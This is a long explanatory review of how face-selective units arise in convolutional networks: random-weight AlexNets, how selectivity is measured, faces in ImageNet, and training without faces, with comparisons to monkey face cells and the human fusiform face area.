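# Face-selective units in deep networks trained without face-specific priors

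## What a face-selective unit is and how it is measured

A face-selective unit is an artificial neuron in a computer vision network whose average response to pictures of faces is reliably higher than its response to pictures of other things. Researchers have found such units in networks trained to name objects, in networks trained on photographs without labels, and even in untrained networks with random connection strengths. None of these networks had a built-in face template, and in most cases no label in the training data marked a face. Monkeys and humans have brain cells and regions that also respond more strongly to faces, and neuroscientists have long argued about where this selectivity comes from. Both the term "face-selective" and the ways of measuring selectivity come from their work.

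### Face cells and the fusiform face area

Around 1970 the neuroscientist Charles Gross and his colleagues reported that some neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region specialised for recognising objects, fired most strongly to complex things such as a hand or a face. Tsao and Livingstone (2008), in *Mechanisms of Face Perception*, recall that few people accepted the claim at first. Doubters had a reasonable worry that a cell that fires to faces might be tuned to something simpler that faces contain, such as a round outline. Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984), in *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque*, made the first systematic survey, using stimuli that ranged from edges and bars to models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces. Whenever a neuron responded, they tried to isolate the feature responsible. Tsao and Livingstone describe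 a later case in which a cell responded to the face of a toy monkey and also to two black dots above a horizontal bar inside a disk. The cell did not respond when the dots, the bar or the outline was missing.

Face cells also cluster. In *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells* (2006), Doris Tsao and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to find the largest face-responsive region in two macaques, then recorded from single neurons there. Of the neurons that responded to pictures, 97% were strongly face-selective. Macaques have six of these "face patches" in each hemisphere, according to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*.

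The best-known human counterpart is the fusiform face area (FFA), a region on the underside of the temporal lobe that Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues named in 1997. It responds to faces in photographs and line drawings, and to animal faces. Its response to two-tone pictures of faces is almost twice as strong when they are upright as when they are upside down. When people look at the familiar drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two profiles, the FFA responds more while they see the profiles. In *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, Kanwisher (2017) attributes the influence of the 1997 paper less to the finding than to the method, the functional localiser. The experimenter shows each person a standard set of pictures sorted by category, marks the patch of cortex that responds more to one category, and uses that patch for further tests. Researchers later applied almost the same procedure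 to artificial networks.

### Inborn, learned, or general expertise

Researchers still dispute what the FFA does. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, argue that face perception has its own cortical network, which few if any other mental functions share. Supporters of the expertise hypothesis argue that the FFA processes any class of similar-looking things that a person has long practice telling apart. Nearly everyone is an expert on faces, but some people are also experts on birds or cars, and imaging studies have found FFA responses to birds and cars that depend on experience. In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues proposed that the brain encodes both faces and objects in a pattern of activity spread over much of the visual cortex, so the FFA's weak responses to a shoe may be part of the code for shoes.

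The evidence is mixed on whether the preference for faces is inborn. *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) reviews experiments in which human newborns, some of them minutes old, look longer at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes over a mouth. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face show a similar bias. But monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop normal face patches. Studies of human infants differ on when face responses first appear. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (Kosakowski and colleagues) found a face response near the site of the adult FFA even in the youngest babies scanned, while the scalp recordings in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* showed one only after four months. The two methods pick up different signals, so both results may be right.

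Tsao and Livingstone point out that another patch of visual cortex specialises in written words, and writing is too recent for a region specialised in it to have evolved. Experience can therefore produce at least one specialised region, but this does not show that experience produced the FFA.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Thye and Richardson (2026), in *Fusiform face area development correlates with development in higher-order social brain regions*, set out three compatible hypotheses about how the fusiform face area (FFA) develops. Babies may look at faces because social contact is rewarding, and the FFA develops as a result. An inborn template deep in the brain may steer babies' eyes towards face-like shapes, though the researchers note that nobody has direct evidence of one. Or babies may see a great many faces, close up and in the centre of view, so that cells that process this part of the visual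 field and are already suited to curved shapes become face cells through repetition. An ordinary vision network gets no social reward and does not direct its gaze, so it can be used to test how much face selectivity exposure alone can produce.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, also give a practical reason for using networks. Experimenters cannot fully control an animal's exposure to one category, but they can choose every picture given to a network.

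### From an image to a layer of responses

Most of the relevant studies use convolutional networks, and many use one called AlexNet. A photograph enters AlexNet as a grid of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small block of numbers called weights. The program lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that covers it, adds up the products and replaces any negative sum with zero. It then repeats this with the same filter on the next patch. The filter's outputs across the whole image form a map, or channel, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern.

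The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, so it responds to combinations of the patterns the previous layer detected. A pooling step between some layers replaces each small neighbourhood of a map with a single value, which makes later responses less dependent on exact position. Three "fully connected" layers follow the five convolutional layers. Each of their units receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and the last layer gives one score per object category.

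The fifth convolutional layer has 256 filters, and each produces a map of 13 by 13 values. Baek and colleagues count every value as a separate unit, which makes 256 × 13 × 13 = 43,264 units, because they found that units of the same filter differed in selectivity at different positions. Other researchers pool each map into one number and score whole filters. A statement like "3% of units are face-selective" is hard to interpret without knowing whether a unit is a single value or a whole filter.

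Training changes only the network's weights, which start as random numbers. In supervised training, the program shows the network a labelled photograph, compares the output scores with the correct label, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, and Baek and colleagues went through their training images 90 times. The number of layers, the size of the filters and the order of the operations stay as the designer set them. An untrained AlexNet therefore already has 43,264 units in its fifth layer and some tolerance to shifts in position, but its filters have not yet been shaped by images.

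### Finding the units with a localiser

Baek and colleagues took their localiser images from a set made for human fMRI. The images were greyscale pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs, and faces that had been cut up and scrambled. They matched the categories for brightness, contrast, size and position so that a unit could not qualify as face-selective just by responding to, for example, bright pictures. They ran 200 images of each category through the network and recorded every unit's response. They counted a unit as face-selective if its responses to faces were significantly higher than its responses to every other category, using a standard rank test with a significance threshold of 0.001.

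With 200 pictures per category, a difference of only about a third of a standard deviation is enough to reach that threshold, by the usual formula for comparing two averages. Passing the test shows that a preference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of pictures, but it doesn't show whether the preference is large.

A second weakness is that the experimenter picks the comparison categories. A unit that responds more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers and chairs might respond even more to clocks, and a test without clocks would miss this. Neuroscientists had the same worry about face cells. Tsao and Livingstone cite a 2004 experiment in which Peter Földiák and colleagues showed monkeys between 600 and 1,200 pictures drawn at random from image archives. The cells fell into two groups, predominantly face-selective or not, with no smooth spread between them. One would expect a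 smooth spread if face cells were general shape detectors that happened to suit faces.

For network units, researchers more often check selectivity with a new set of images. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used one localiser to find face, body, scene and word units in a trained AlexNet. They then tested the same units on 400 colour images with more varied content, and the units remained selective for the same categories.

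### Putting a number on selectivity

To say how strongly a unit favours faces, Baek and colleagues compute a selectivity index:

index = (mean response to faces − mean response to non-faces) ÷ √((σ²_face + σ²_non-face) ÷ 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation, the typical spread of a unit's responses from one picture to the next. If a unit has a mean response of 1.2 to faces and 0.4 to everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both cases, its index is the difference in means (0.8) divided by the pooled standard deviation (also 0.8), or 1.0, where zero would mean no preference.

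A score of 1.0 shows a clear preference for faces, but responses to faces and non-faces still overlap considerably. If the responses followed bell curves, a randomly chosen face would produce a stronger response than a randomly chosen non-face about 76% of the time. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* reports higher values for face patches in living monkeys, using a measure of the same type called d′ ("d-prime"). The average for face-patch units ranged from 1.46 to 3.71 across four macaques, compared with 0.15 for sites in the primary visual cortex of a fifth. Those monkeys saw natural scenes rather than matched greyscale cut-outs, so the comparison is only rough.

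The other common measure is a ratio. Under the 2:1 rule, a unit is face-selective if its mean response to faces is at least twice its mean response to non-faces. The unit above meets this rule, with a ratio of 1.2 ÷ 0.4 = 3. Researchers often write the ratio as a difference over a sum, here (1.2 − 0.4) ÷ (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.5. On this scale, the 2:1 rule becomes a cut-off of one third. The face-patch recordings in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* averaged about 0.63 in both monkeys, equivalent to a ratio of more than four to one.

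The two measures can give opposite results because the ratio does not account for spread. Suppose a unit has means of 5.2 and 4.4, again with standard deviations of 0.8. Its index is still 1.0, but its ratio is under 1.2, so it fails the 2:1 rule. A unit with means of 0.3 and 0.1 and the same standard deviations passes with a ratio of 3:1, but its index is only 0.25. Confusingly, some papers use the name "face selectivity index" (FSI) for one measure and some for the other.

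### Do the measures agree, and do they find the units that matter?

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures: the ratio, d′, a rank test like Baek's, and a set of t-tests comparing faces with each other category. Their main network was a VGG-16, a deeper relative of AlexNet, trained both to recognise individual people and to name objects. Because its training included many labelled faces, its face units are not evidence about learners without face-specific priors. It was still a sensible network for testing the measures, because it has a known set of filters whose removal harms face recognition in particular.

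The share of units classed as face-selective depended heavily on the measure. The ratio rule identified up to 20% of single units in a layer, while none of the other three measures identified more than 3%. When Lado and Dobs scored whole filters instead, d′ gave the highest share, at up to 35%. Face selectivity rose steadily from early to late layers only under the ratio measure, so the common observation that face units become more frequent with depth can depend on the measure used.

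To find out which filters the network needed, they lesioned individual filters by setting their output to zero and measured how much performance fell. They then compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by selectivity. The ratio measure matched the lesion ranking best, but the correlation was a weak −0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in rank. The minus sign is presumably there because rank 1 marks the most important filter. The other three measures largely agreed with each other and matched the lesion ranking less well.

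In another test of usefulness, Lado and Dobs selected 96 filters with each measure and trained a simple classifier on the filters' responses to tell 100 people apart. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four measures. They read this as a sign that the measures capture comparable information. It could also mean that a network trained on identities spreads the information so widely that many different sets of 96 filters would work. Comparing the four measures with each other cannot show which explanation is right.

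They also compared trained and untrained networks of the same kind. From the middle layers onward, the four measures agreed better in the trained network, and agreement increased with depth only after training. The number of face units found in a random network therefore depends more on the choice of measure than the number found in a trained one. These results come from one architecture and one set of localiser images, and Prince and colleagues found that the choice mattered less. In their network, the 2:1 rule and the t-test gave different numbers of units, but the units from both had very similar response profiles on new pictures.

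### Detecting a face and knowing whose it is

The classifier test above used identification, telling 100 people apart, to judge selectivity, which concerns detecting whether a face is present. Tsao and Livingstone write, "A good detector should be poor at individual recognition and vice versa." A detector has to respond to what all faces have in common, the T-shaped arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, and disregard the differences that identification depends on.

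When mean responses are the same, Baek's formula gives a lower index to a unit whose responses vary more from face to face. If the example unit kept its two means but responded almost equally to every face, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for faces, its index would rise from 1.0 to about 1.4. If it instead responded strongly to some people and hardly at all to others, with a standard deviation of 1.4, its index would drop to 0.7, even though its responses would carry more information about who is in the picture.

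Tsao and Livingstone suspect that the brain first detects whether a face is present and identifies it only if it finds one. They cite a patient, CK, who was severely impaired at recognising objects but recognised upright faces normally. When shown a painting of a face made of vegetables, CK saw the face but not the vegetables. People with prosopagnosia, by contrast, have a specific inability to recognise faces. Together, these cases are good evidence that the brain processes faces and objects by separate routes. They are weaker evidence that detection and identification are separate stages within the face route, and Tsao and Livingstone concede that the same cells might do both.

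### Faces in a dataset that has no face category

The standard training set in this field is ImageNet, a labelled photo collection that researchers usually use in a version with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. None of the categories is "face", but *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) gave an early sign that a network trained on these images might still form a face detector. The researchers built a tool that displays every channel of a network live while a person moves in front of a webcam. In a near-copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, channel 151 of the fifth layer responded wherever a face appeared, even as the scale, pose and lighting changed. The nine training patches that activated it most strongly were all human faces, but it also responded to a cat and to lions.

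This observation was made by eye, without a localiser or statistics. The same tool also showed that judging units this way can easily mislead. Another channel appeared to detect only dog faces, based on its top nine images, but it also responded to the flowers on a blanket.

Yosinski and colleagues attributed the face channel to its usefulness, since a face is partial evidence about what else is in the photograph. The contents of ImageNet make that plausible. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran a commercial face detector over 1,431,093 training and test images and had crowd workers correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, 17% of the total. Only three ImageNet categories are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The other faces belong to bystanders, drivers, musicians and people modelling clothes.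 Faces appear in 59% of the clothing images and 48% of the musical instrument images, but in under 2% of the bird images, so detecting faces would help a network distinguish instruments from birds.

When Yang and colleagues blurred every face in the pictures used to train and test networks, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. Either faces add little to the information in the rest of the picture, or networks make up for the loss by using other cues.

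The count covers only human faces, but ImageNet also contains many animals. The automatic detector falsely reported 32 human faces in a sample of 50 gorilla pictures and 20 in 50 pictures of Bernese mountain dogs. Crowd workers removed most of these errors from the count, but the animals, which also have two eyes above a nose and mouth, stayed in the training set.

### Four meanings of "without face-specific priors"

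A face-specific prior is anything built into a system specifically for faces, such as a template or a dedicated pathway. Researchers who describe a network as free of such priors may mean any of four things.

The least demanding meaning of "without face-specific priors" is that no training label names a face. Yosinski's network meets this condition, although many thousands of its training photographs contained faces. One of its labels, "bridegroom", is close to a face label, since 97.5% of the pictures in that category contain a face.

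Prince and colleagues used no labels. Their main network learned by self-supervision. The training procedure made altered copies of each photograph and adjusted the weights until copies of the same photograph produced similar outputs, while different photographs remained distinguishable. A face unit in that network therefore cannot be a by-product of learning to name object categories. The photographs still came from ImageNet, so the frequency and prominence of faces reflected the choices of human photographers.

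Removing face images from the training set tests whether the units need exposure to faces. Baek and colleagues selected by eye 500 ImageNet categories that had no recognisable faces and trained a network on those. Training can still use object labels, so this is not simply a stricter version of training without labels. The strength of the evidence depends on how thoroughly faces were removed and whether animal faces were removed too.

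The most radical option is to skip training, which leaves the weights at their random starting values. If a unit in such a network responds more to faces, the preference can only come from the architecture, the random weights and the pictures the experimenter chose for the localiser.

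## Networks with random weights

To see what units prefer before any training, Baek and colleagues removed the three fully connected layers from an AlexNet and drew the weights of its five convolutional layers from a normal distribution with mean zero. They chose the standard deviation for each layer so that signals kept roughly the same strength from one layer to the next. They then tested the untrained network with their six-category localiser, in which every object appears on a patterned background that shows nothing recognisable. They repeated this with 100 networks, each with its own random weights.

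On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer (0.58%) responded significantly more to faces than to the other categories, with a standard deviation of 63 across networks. Face units made up only 0.008% of the first layer and 0.047% of the second, but 0.49% of the third, and their share rose slowly after that. Baek and colleagues take this as a sign that face selectivity needs several rounds of filtering. Much of the increase may simply reflect the size of the window from which each unit receives input. In AlexNet, this window is 11 pixels wide in the first layer and 51 in the second, but 99 in the third, which is large enough to cover much of a face.

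The number of face-selective units did not differ significantly between filters, so the units did not come from just a few filters. Their average selectivity index was close to that of 158 face cells recorded in monkeys. The units and cells did not differ significantly in a rank test (P = 0.077), but they did in a second test that compares whole distributions (P = 0.0002).

Baek and colleagues also varied the width of the bell curve from 5% to 200% of its standard value and found about as many face units each time. This is limited evidence that the result is robust. If a network only multiplies, adds and sets negative sums to zero, scaling all its weights together mostly just scales its responses, and scale doesn't affect a rank test.

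### What chance predicts

If images from all six categories were interchangeable in their effect on a unit, about 0.01 units per network would be expected to qualify as face-selective by chance. The number is this low because a unit must respond significantly more to faces than to each of the other five categories. With only one comparison, about 22 of the 43,264 units would be expected to pass by chance (43,264 ÷ 2,000), since a two-sided test at P < 0.001 gives a false positive once in 1,000 tests and half of those are in favour of faces.

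So luck in the choice of pictures cannot produce 250 units, but the units may be responding to something other than faces as such. The test detects any consistent difference between two sets of pictures, and photographs of different things nearly always differ in some consistent way. Baek and colleagues matched their categories for simple properties such as brightness, but they could not match everything. The pictures of faces all have roughly the same outline and inner layout, while a hand or a chair can take many shapes. Repeating the experiment with 100 networks doesn't rule out the influence of such differences, because all 100 received the same pictures.

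### Faces, or something that pictures of faces share

To check what the units respond to, Baek and colleagues compared whole faces with scrambled faces, which keep the parts but lose the arrangement, and with "texforms", synthetic images that keep a face's local texture but lose its overall form. The units responded much more to whole faces than to either, and no more to the altered faces than to ordinary objects. The scrambled comparison is weak evidence if the units were selected partly for responding more to faces than to scrambled faces, as the selection rule implies. Texforms played no part in the selection, so the weaker response to them is informative evidence that the units don't respond to skin texture alone.

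The units also still preferred faces when the researchers moved, resized or rotated both the faces and the objects within a fairly wide range. Some responded equally to a face from the front and from the side. Convolution and pooling give any network, trained or not, some tolerance of this kind.

Baek and colleagues also studied what the face units prefer by constructing the images that they respond to most strongly, using two methods. In the first, they showed the network 2,500 images of light and dark blobs at random positions, added the images together with each one weighted by the unit's response, and used the sum as the starting point for the next round. After 100 rounds, the face units' images had a vaguely face-like arrangement. In the second, a genetic algorithm searched for images made by a generator, keeping the five best of each batch and recombining the rest. The generator had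 been trained on ImageNet, which includes photographs with faces, so its face-like output is poor evidence about an untrained network. The first method is a cleaner test because the blobs aren't derived from photographs.

The researchers measured the likeness by correlating each preferred image, pixel by pixel, with the 200 faces from the localiser. Face units' images had higher correlations than those of units that preferred any other category, but not by a wide margin. For the closest comparison, the effect size reported with the blob method means that a face unit's image would have the higher correlation in about 58 of 100 random pairings, compared with 50 by chance.

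### Reading faces out of random responses

A preference is more interesting if something can use it. Baek and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, to sort pictures into faces and non-faces from the network's responses. They used pictures that had played no part in selecting the units. Even a single face unit gave the classifier better-than-chance accuracy. With 465 face units, it did about as well as with all 43,264 units in the layer. (That figure is far above the average of 250. Ten untrained networks elsewhere in the paper seem to average about 427, so the selection rules may have differed slightly between analyses.)

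Face units also beat equal numbers of "non-selective" units by a clear margin, but the researchers had picked the latter for having no preference among the categories, so they were bound to be of little use. In a fairer comparison, a classifier given only the units selective for hands, horns, flowers and chairs detected faces about as well as one given the face units. Low responses from units that prefer other categories also carry information about whether a face is present. This fits the distributed code that Haxby and colleagues proposed for the human brain.

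The classifier learned from labelled faces. The random network's responses made faces easy to separate from five other kinds of picture, and the labels identified which side of the boundary was "face".

### Why horns did better than faces

Baek and colleagues also counted the units that preferred each of the other categories. In the network with 465 face units, 772 units preferred horns, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and 7 hands. Face units far outnumbered hand units, but no theory of social vision predicts so many more horn units than face units.

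They explain this by how similar the pictures in a category are. Suppose a random unit adds up the brightness in its window, with some weights positive and some negative. If every picture in a category has light and dark in the same places, the sum is nearly the same for each picture, and its value depends on the random weights. Among tens of thousands of units, some will have a high sum for that category and lower sums for the others. If the pictures differ a lot, as pictures of chairs do, the sums vary, their average moves towards the middle, and hardly any unit reliably responds more strongly to that category than to others.

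To test this, the researchers presented all 1,000 ImageNet categories, plus a set of faces, to random networks. They measured how tightly each category clustered in the fifth layer with a silhouette index:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

Here a is the distance from a picture's responses to the centre of its own category, and b is the average distance between the centres of different categories. If a is 4 and b is 5, the index is 0.2. An index near zero means the pictures in a category lie about as far from their own centre as the centres of different categories lie from each other.

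Selective units appeared for 39 of the 1,000 categories. One was the gazania, a daisy-like flower, and scrambling the gazania images abolished the preference, as it had for faces. Categories with tighter clusters had more selective units, with a correlation of 0.585, which accounts for about a third of the variation in the number of units. No selective units appeared for categories with an index below 0.036.

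The correlation is partly built in, because a unit passes the selection test when the gap between categories is large compared with the spread within them, and the silhouette index measures nearly the same thing for the whole layer. It still correctly points to the images as the place to look for an explanation. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found something similar without any localiser. They passed photographs through 20 untrained ResNet-18 networks, which have a deeper design, and looked for response patterns in one network that could be predicted from another's activity. Some patterns appeared in all 20, although the networks had no weights in common. Chen and Bonner attribute these shared patterns to the statistics of the images alone, which would also explain why face units appear with every new draw of random weights.

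Other experiments from this line of work also indicate that untrained networks contain units selective for categories other than faces. In a first report, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) found face units in an AlexNet with shuffled weights even when faces were compared with 15 other classes. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* applies the same approach to nine kinds of ordinary object and reports units in a random AlexNet that are selective for monitors, beds and chairs, among others. Baek and colleagues conclude that face selectivity may not be a special kind of tuning.

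### A second set of pictures

If the clustering explanation is right, random units respond to whatever the pictures of a category have in common, so they may lose their preference when the pictures come from a different source. Prince and colleagues tested this as a control for their trained networks. They drew their localiser from the same image collection as Baek and colleagues, but compared faces, bodies, scenes, written words and objects. In the first fully connected layer of an untrained AlexNet, 14.6% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words, against 35.7% after training.

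The share is much higher than Baek's 0.58% because it combines four categories, comes from a later layer and uses a more lenient threshold. The strength of the preferences is easier to compare. The average t value was 6.6 in the untrained network and 13.4 in the trained one. A t value grows with both the size of a difference and the number of pictures. With 288 pictures in each main category, these values correspond to differences of about 0.55 and 1.1 standard deviations.

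Then Prince and colleagues switched to the colour pictures that their trained units had handled well. The untrained units' preferences did not carry over.

Two studies from 2026 found the same result in other networks. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) picked out candidate face units in an untrained ResNet-50 with one set of pictures and tested them on two others, one in colour on a white background and one in greyscale on patterned backgrounds. The candidates did not keep their preference for faces. Neither did candidates from the early layers of trained networks, where filters respond to simple features such as edges and textures. This suggests that face units in untrained networks also depend on simple features that happen to go with faces in one set of pictures.

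Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, examined 20 untrained networks, five of each of four designs. To count a unit as selective, they required a t value above 7 against every other category, and no network had units that met this criterion across faces, bodies and scenes. When they lowered the threshold to 3, they found selective units, but the units' preferences did not consistently replicate with new pictures. They conclude that training is essential for category selectivity.

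The thresholds explain part of the disagreement. With 288 pictures per category, a t value of 7 requires a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Baek's rule requires only about a third of a standard deviation, which is much closer to the lenient setting. Many weak preferences will therefore count as selectivity under Baek's rule but not under the stricter one. But no choice of threshold explains the failure on new pictures.

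Baek and colleagues tested the units on four new sets of pictures: 50 unused faces from the original collection, 16 faces from an experiment on monkeys, 50 photographs of celebrities and other people from a face recognition dataset, and 50 computer-generated faces. They reported that the units responded more to all four sets than to non-faces. However, the last three sets contain only faces, and comparing them with non-faces from the old localiser changes both what the pictures show and how they were prepared. A close-up portrait without the patterned background might excite a unit for reasons unrelated to the face, and a clock photographed in the same style might excite it as much. The unused faces from the original collection avoid this problem because they have the same format as the old localiser, but for that reason they show only that the preference extends to more pictures of the same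 sort. Prince and colleagues changed the faces and the non-faces together, which is a harder and more relevant test.

The rebuttal is also imperfect, because its main figures come from a layer that Baek and colleagues had discarded, with different comparison categories and a different selection rule. To settle the matter, one could select units in the fifth layer of AlexNet by Baek's rule, test them on a second collection with new faces and new non-faces in a common format, and then repeat the process with the two collections swapped. If the units prefer faces both times, Baek's claim survives. On present evidence it probably would not, at least for most of the 250 units, because three groups using different networks found that the preference did not hold up.

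### Beauty in random weights

Shu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to attractiveness in *The Spontaneous Emergence of "A Sense of Beauty" in Untrained Deep Neural Networks*. They used an image generator to make 150 faces of Asian women and altered each one in steps along a direction that a model had learned from people's judgements of beauty. In one version, this gave eight levels of beauty for every face. They presented the pictures to an untrained AlexNet and called a unit "beauty-selective" if its response varied significantly with the level of beauty (P < 0.01) and did not depend on which way the face was turned.

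By this definition, 2.4% of units in the fifth layer were beauty-selective, about four times the share that Baek found to be face-selective. About 1% of units would pass a threshold of 0.01 by chance, so the excess is about 1.4 percentage points. In an AlexNet trained on photographs, 1.39% of units passed, which is only slightly above chance.

Several details make it hard to interpret these units as beauty detectors. Their share was highest in the first layer, where each unit receives input from a patch too small to contain a face, and it fell from there to the fifth layer. Shu and colleagues still found such units after cutting up the faces and shuffling the pieces. The fifth layer had no such units when the researchers shifted the average weight slightly below zero. Moving a face along the generator's beauty direction may well change skin smoothness or the contrast around the eyes, and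 a random filter in the first layer can respond to either.

A classifier trained on the generated faces could, however, use the beauty units to predict which of two real photographs people had rated as more attractive, and it did better than one that used raw pixels. The name "sense of beauty" is misleading, because this result shows only that random features can hold information that correlates with a human judgement.

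Training makes a large difference to how well networks predict human reactions to pictures more generally. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (2025) used 72 networks trained on ImageNet, and untrained copies of the same designs, to predict how people rated their feelings about images. Every trained network predicted the ratings better than its untrained copy, and often far better.

### Random networks and the visual cortex

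Baek's result is part of a wider debate about how much of a brain-like response comes from architecture alone. In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on a recent experiment, Wang and Ponce (2025) write that convolutional networks may reflect the brain's principles of visual processing even before training. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* uses an evolutionary search to try out many network designs and keep those whose responses best match brain recordings. With random weights, the winning designs scored higher than networks trained to classify photographs. But using brain data to choose the design is itself a form of fitting, so the network as a whole isn't random even if its weights are.

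The evidence that random-weight networks resemble the visual system is stronger for the early stages of vision than for the regions where face cells are found. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* reports that sufficiently complex random-weight networks predict responses well only in the early areas. Chen and Bonner found that the response patterns shared among their untrained networks matched activity across the human visual cortex much less closely than those shared among trained networks.

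Even the results for early visual areas are disputed. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported that a small untrained network matched human primary visual cortex, or V1, better than a trained one did, while most trained versions did better in an object-selective region further up. Seven months later, in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, the same author, Leutenegger (2026), traced the V1 result to a choice in the analysis. The original method builds a table of how different the brain's responses are to every pair of pictures, does the same for the network, and correlates the two tables. If the analyst does not first subtract each brain location's average response, the brain's table mostly reflects how strongly each picture drives the region as a whole, which in V1 depends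 largely on contrast. The untrained network's table had the same bias, but stronger.

When Leutenegger removed the effect of overall response strength in a second dataset, the untrained network's lead of 0.116 became a deficit of 0.009. With a fitted readout, which finds the best combination of network responses for each brain location, the trained network was ahead in both datasets. A crude baseline that used only brightness and contrast beat them all. Untrained face units may have a similar explanation, since their apparent match to the brain also depends on a choice the experimenter makes before the comparison.

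### What random wiring leaves unexplained

Baek's face units responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones, as face cells in monkeys do. The units favour upright faces because the experimenters used upright faces to find them. Random weights are not biased towards either orientation, since turning every filter in an untrained AlexNet upside down gives another untrained AlexNet that is exactly as likely as the first. If the researchers had inverted every image in their localiser, they should have expected just as many face units, all preferring inverted faces. Random wiring of this kind therefore doesn't explain newborns' preference for face-like blobs, which no experimenter selected.

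The random-network result also does not explain why face patches lie in much the same places from one monkey to the next. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that genes may determine where in the brain such chance preferences survive and sharpen. They also accept that real cortex, unlike a convolutional network, does not apply the same filter at every position, and that face cells in adult animals owe much to experience. They propose that random wiring provides a rough starting point. The experiment shows that this is possible in a network with this architecture, for pictures as regular as these, but it gives no reason to think that random wiring favours faces over horns.

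Finding a few hundred face units in a trained network is little evidence that training produced them if the same network had a few hundred before, so a trained network needs to be compared with an untrained version of itself. Results of such comparisons vary. Prince and colleagues found that training doubled the strength of category preferences, whereas Baek and colleagues found that training on ordinary ImageNet lowered the face units' selectivity index.

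## Networks and animals raised without faces

The faces in ImageNet pictures are only one possible cause of a trained network's face units, because training changes the network in many ways at once. Researchers can isolate the effect of the faces by training a network without them, much as others have raised monkeys that never saw a face. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this with AlexNet in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. They concluded that face-selective responses can develop from experience with other things, and that exposure to faces then sharpens them.

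### Taking the faces out of ImageNet

Xu and colleagues started from ImageNet's 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 categories. A face-detection program screened the pictures, and then two people judged them separately. The researchers removed a picture if either person saw a human or other primate face, even a partial or upside-down one, or any human-like artwork, cartoon or artefact. They then dropped every category with fewer than 640 remaining pictures, which left 662,619 training pictures in 736 categories.

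The strict screening cut the surviving categories from about 1,280 training pictures each to about 900, a loss of 30%, although human faces appear in only 17% of ImageNet pictures overall.

The comparison was less controlled because the "normal" network was a ready-made AlexNet trained on the full set, which had almost twice as many pictures and 264 more categories. Any difference between the two networks could come from the smaller, narrower training set rather than from the lack of faces. A network trained on an equally small set with its faces left in would have separated these two explanations, but Xu and colleagues didn't train one.

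### Detection got worse and identification got better

To test the deprived network on faces, the researchers replaced its fully connected layers with a new two-layer classifier trained on the output of the fifth layer. One version learned to sort pictures into 204 object categories and a face category, using 70 training pictures per category. Another learned to distinguish 133 people, using 250 photographs of each. The researchers did the same with the normal AlexNet, then repeated the whole procedure with a ResNet-18.

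| Network | Faces correctly sorted from objects | Photographs matched to the right person (133 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, deprived | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| AlexNet, normal | 93.9% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-18, deprived | 92.9% | 65.3% |
| ResNet-18, normal | 96.0% | 59.8% |

The deprived AlexNet missed 13.5% of faces and the normal one 6.1%, although the paper's abstract reports no significant deficit in face categorisation. With more than 900 test faces, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of pictures. The deprived versions of both AlexNet and ResNet-18 were slightly better than the normal ones at telling people apart. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so differences of a few points could be variation between training runs, though it is reassuring that the two designs agree.

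Xu and colleagues explain both results by how tightly faces cluster. In the deprived AlexNet, the fifth layer's responses to different faces were less alike than in the normal network, and its responses to faces and bowling pins were more alike. Neither network had been trained to name either category. Looser clustering makes faces harder to separate from objects but easier to tell apart from one another, which fits the trade-off between detection and identification that Tsao and Livingstone described. The normal network's tighter clustering also makes sense given its training, because the label "saxophone" applies whoever is playing, so learning it doesn't require a network to keep the players' faces distinct.

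Only the convolutional layers were trained without faces. The identification classifier was trained on 33,250 labelled face photographs, and its first layer has about 177 million weights (43,264 × 4,096), nearly three times as many as all of AlexNet. A classifier that large can learn much of the identification task itself. The study lacks a baseline that puts the same classifier on an untrained AlexNet, which matters because Baek and colleagues had shown that even responses from an untrained network can separate faces from objects.

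### Two channels out of 256

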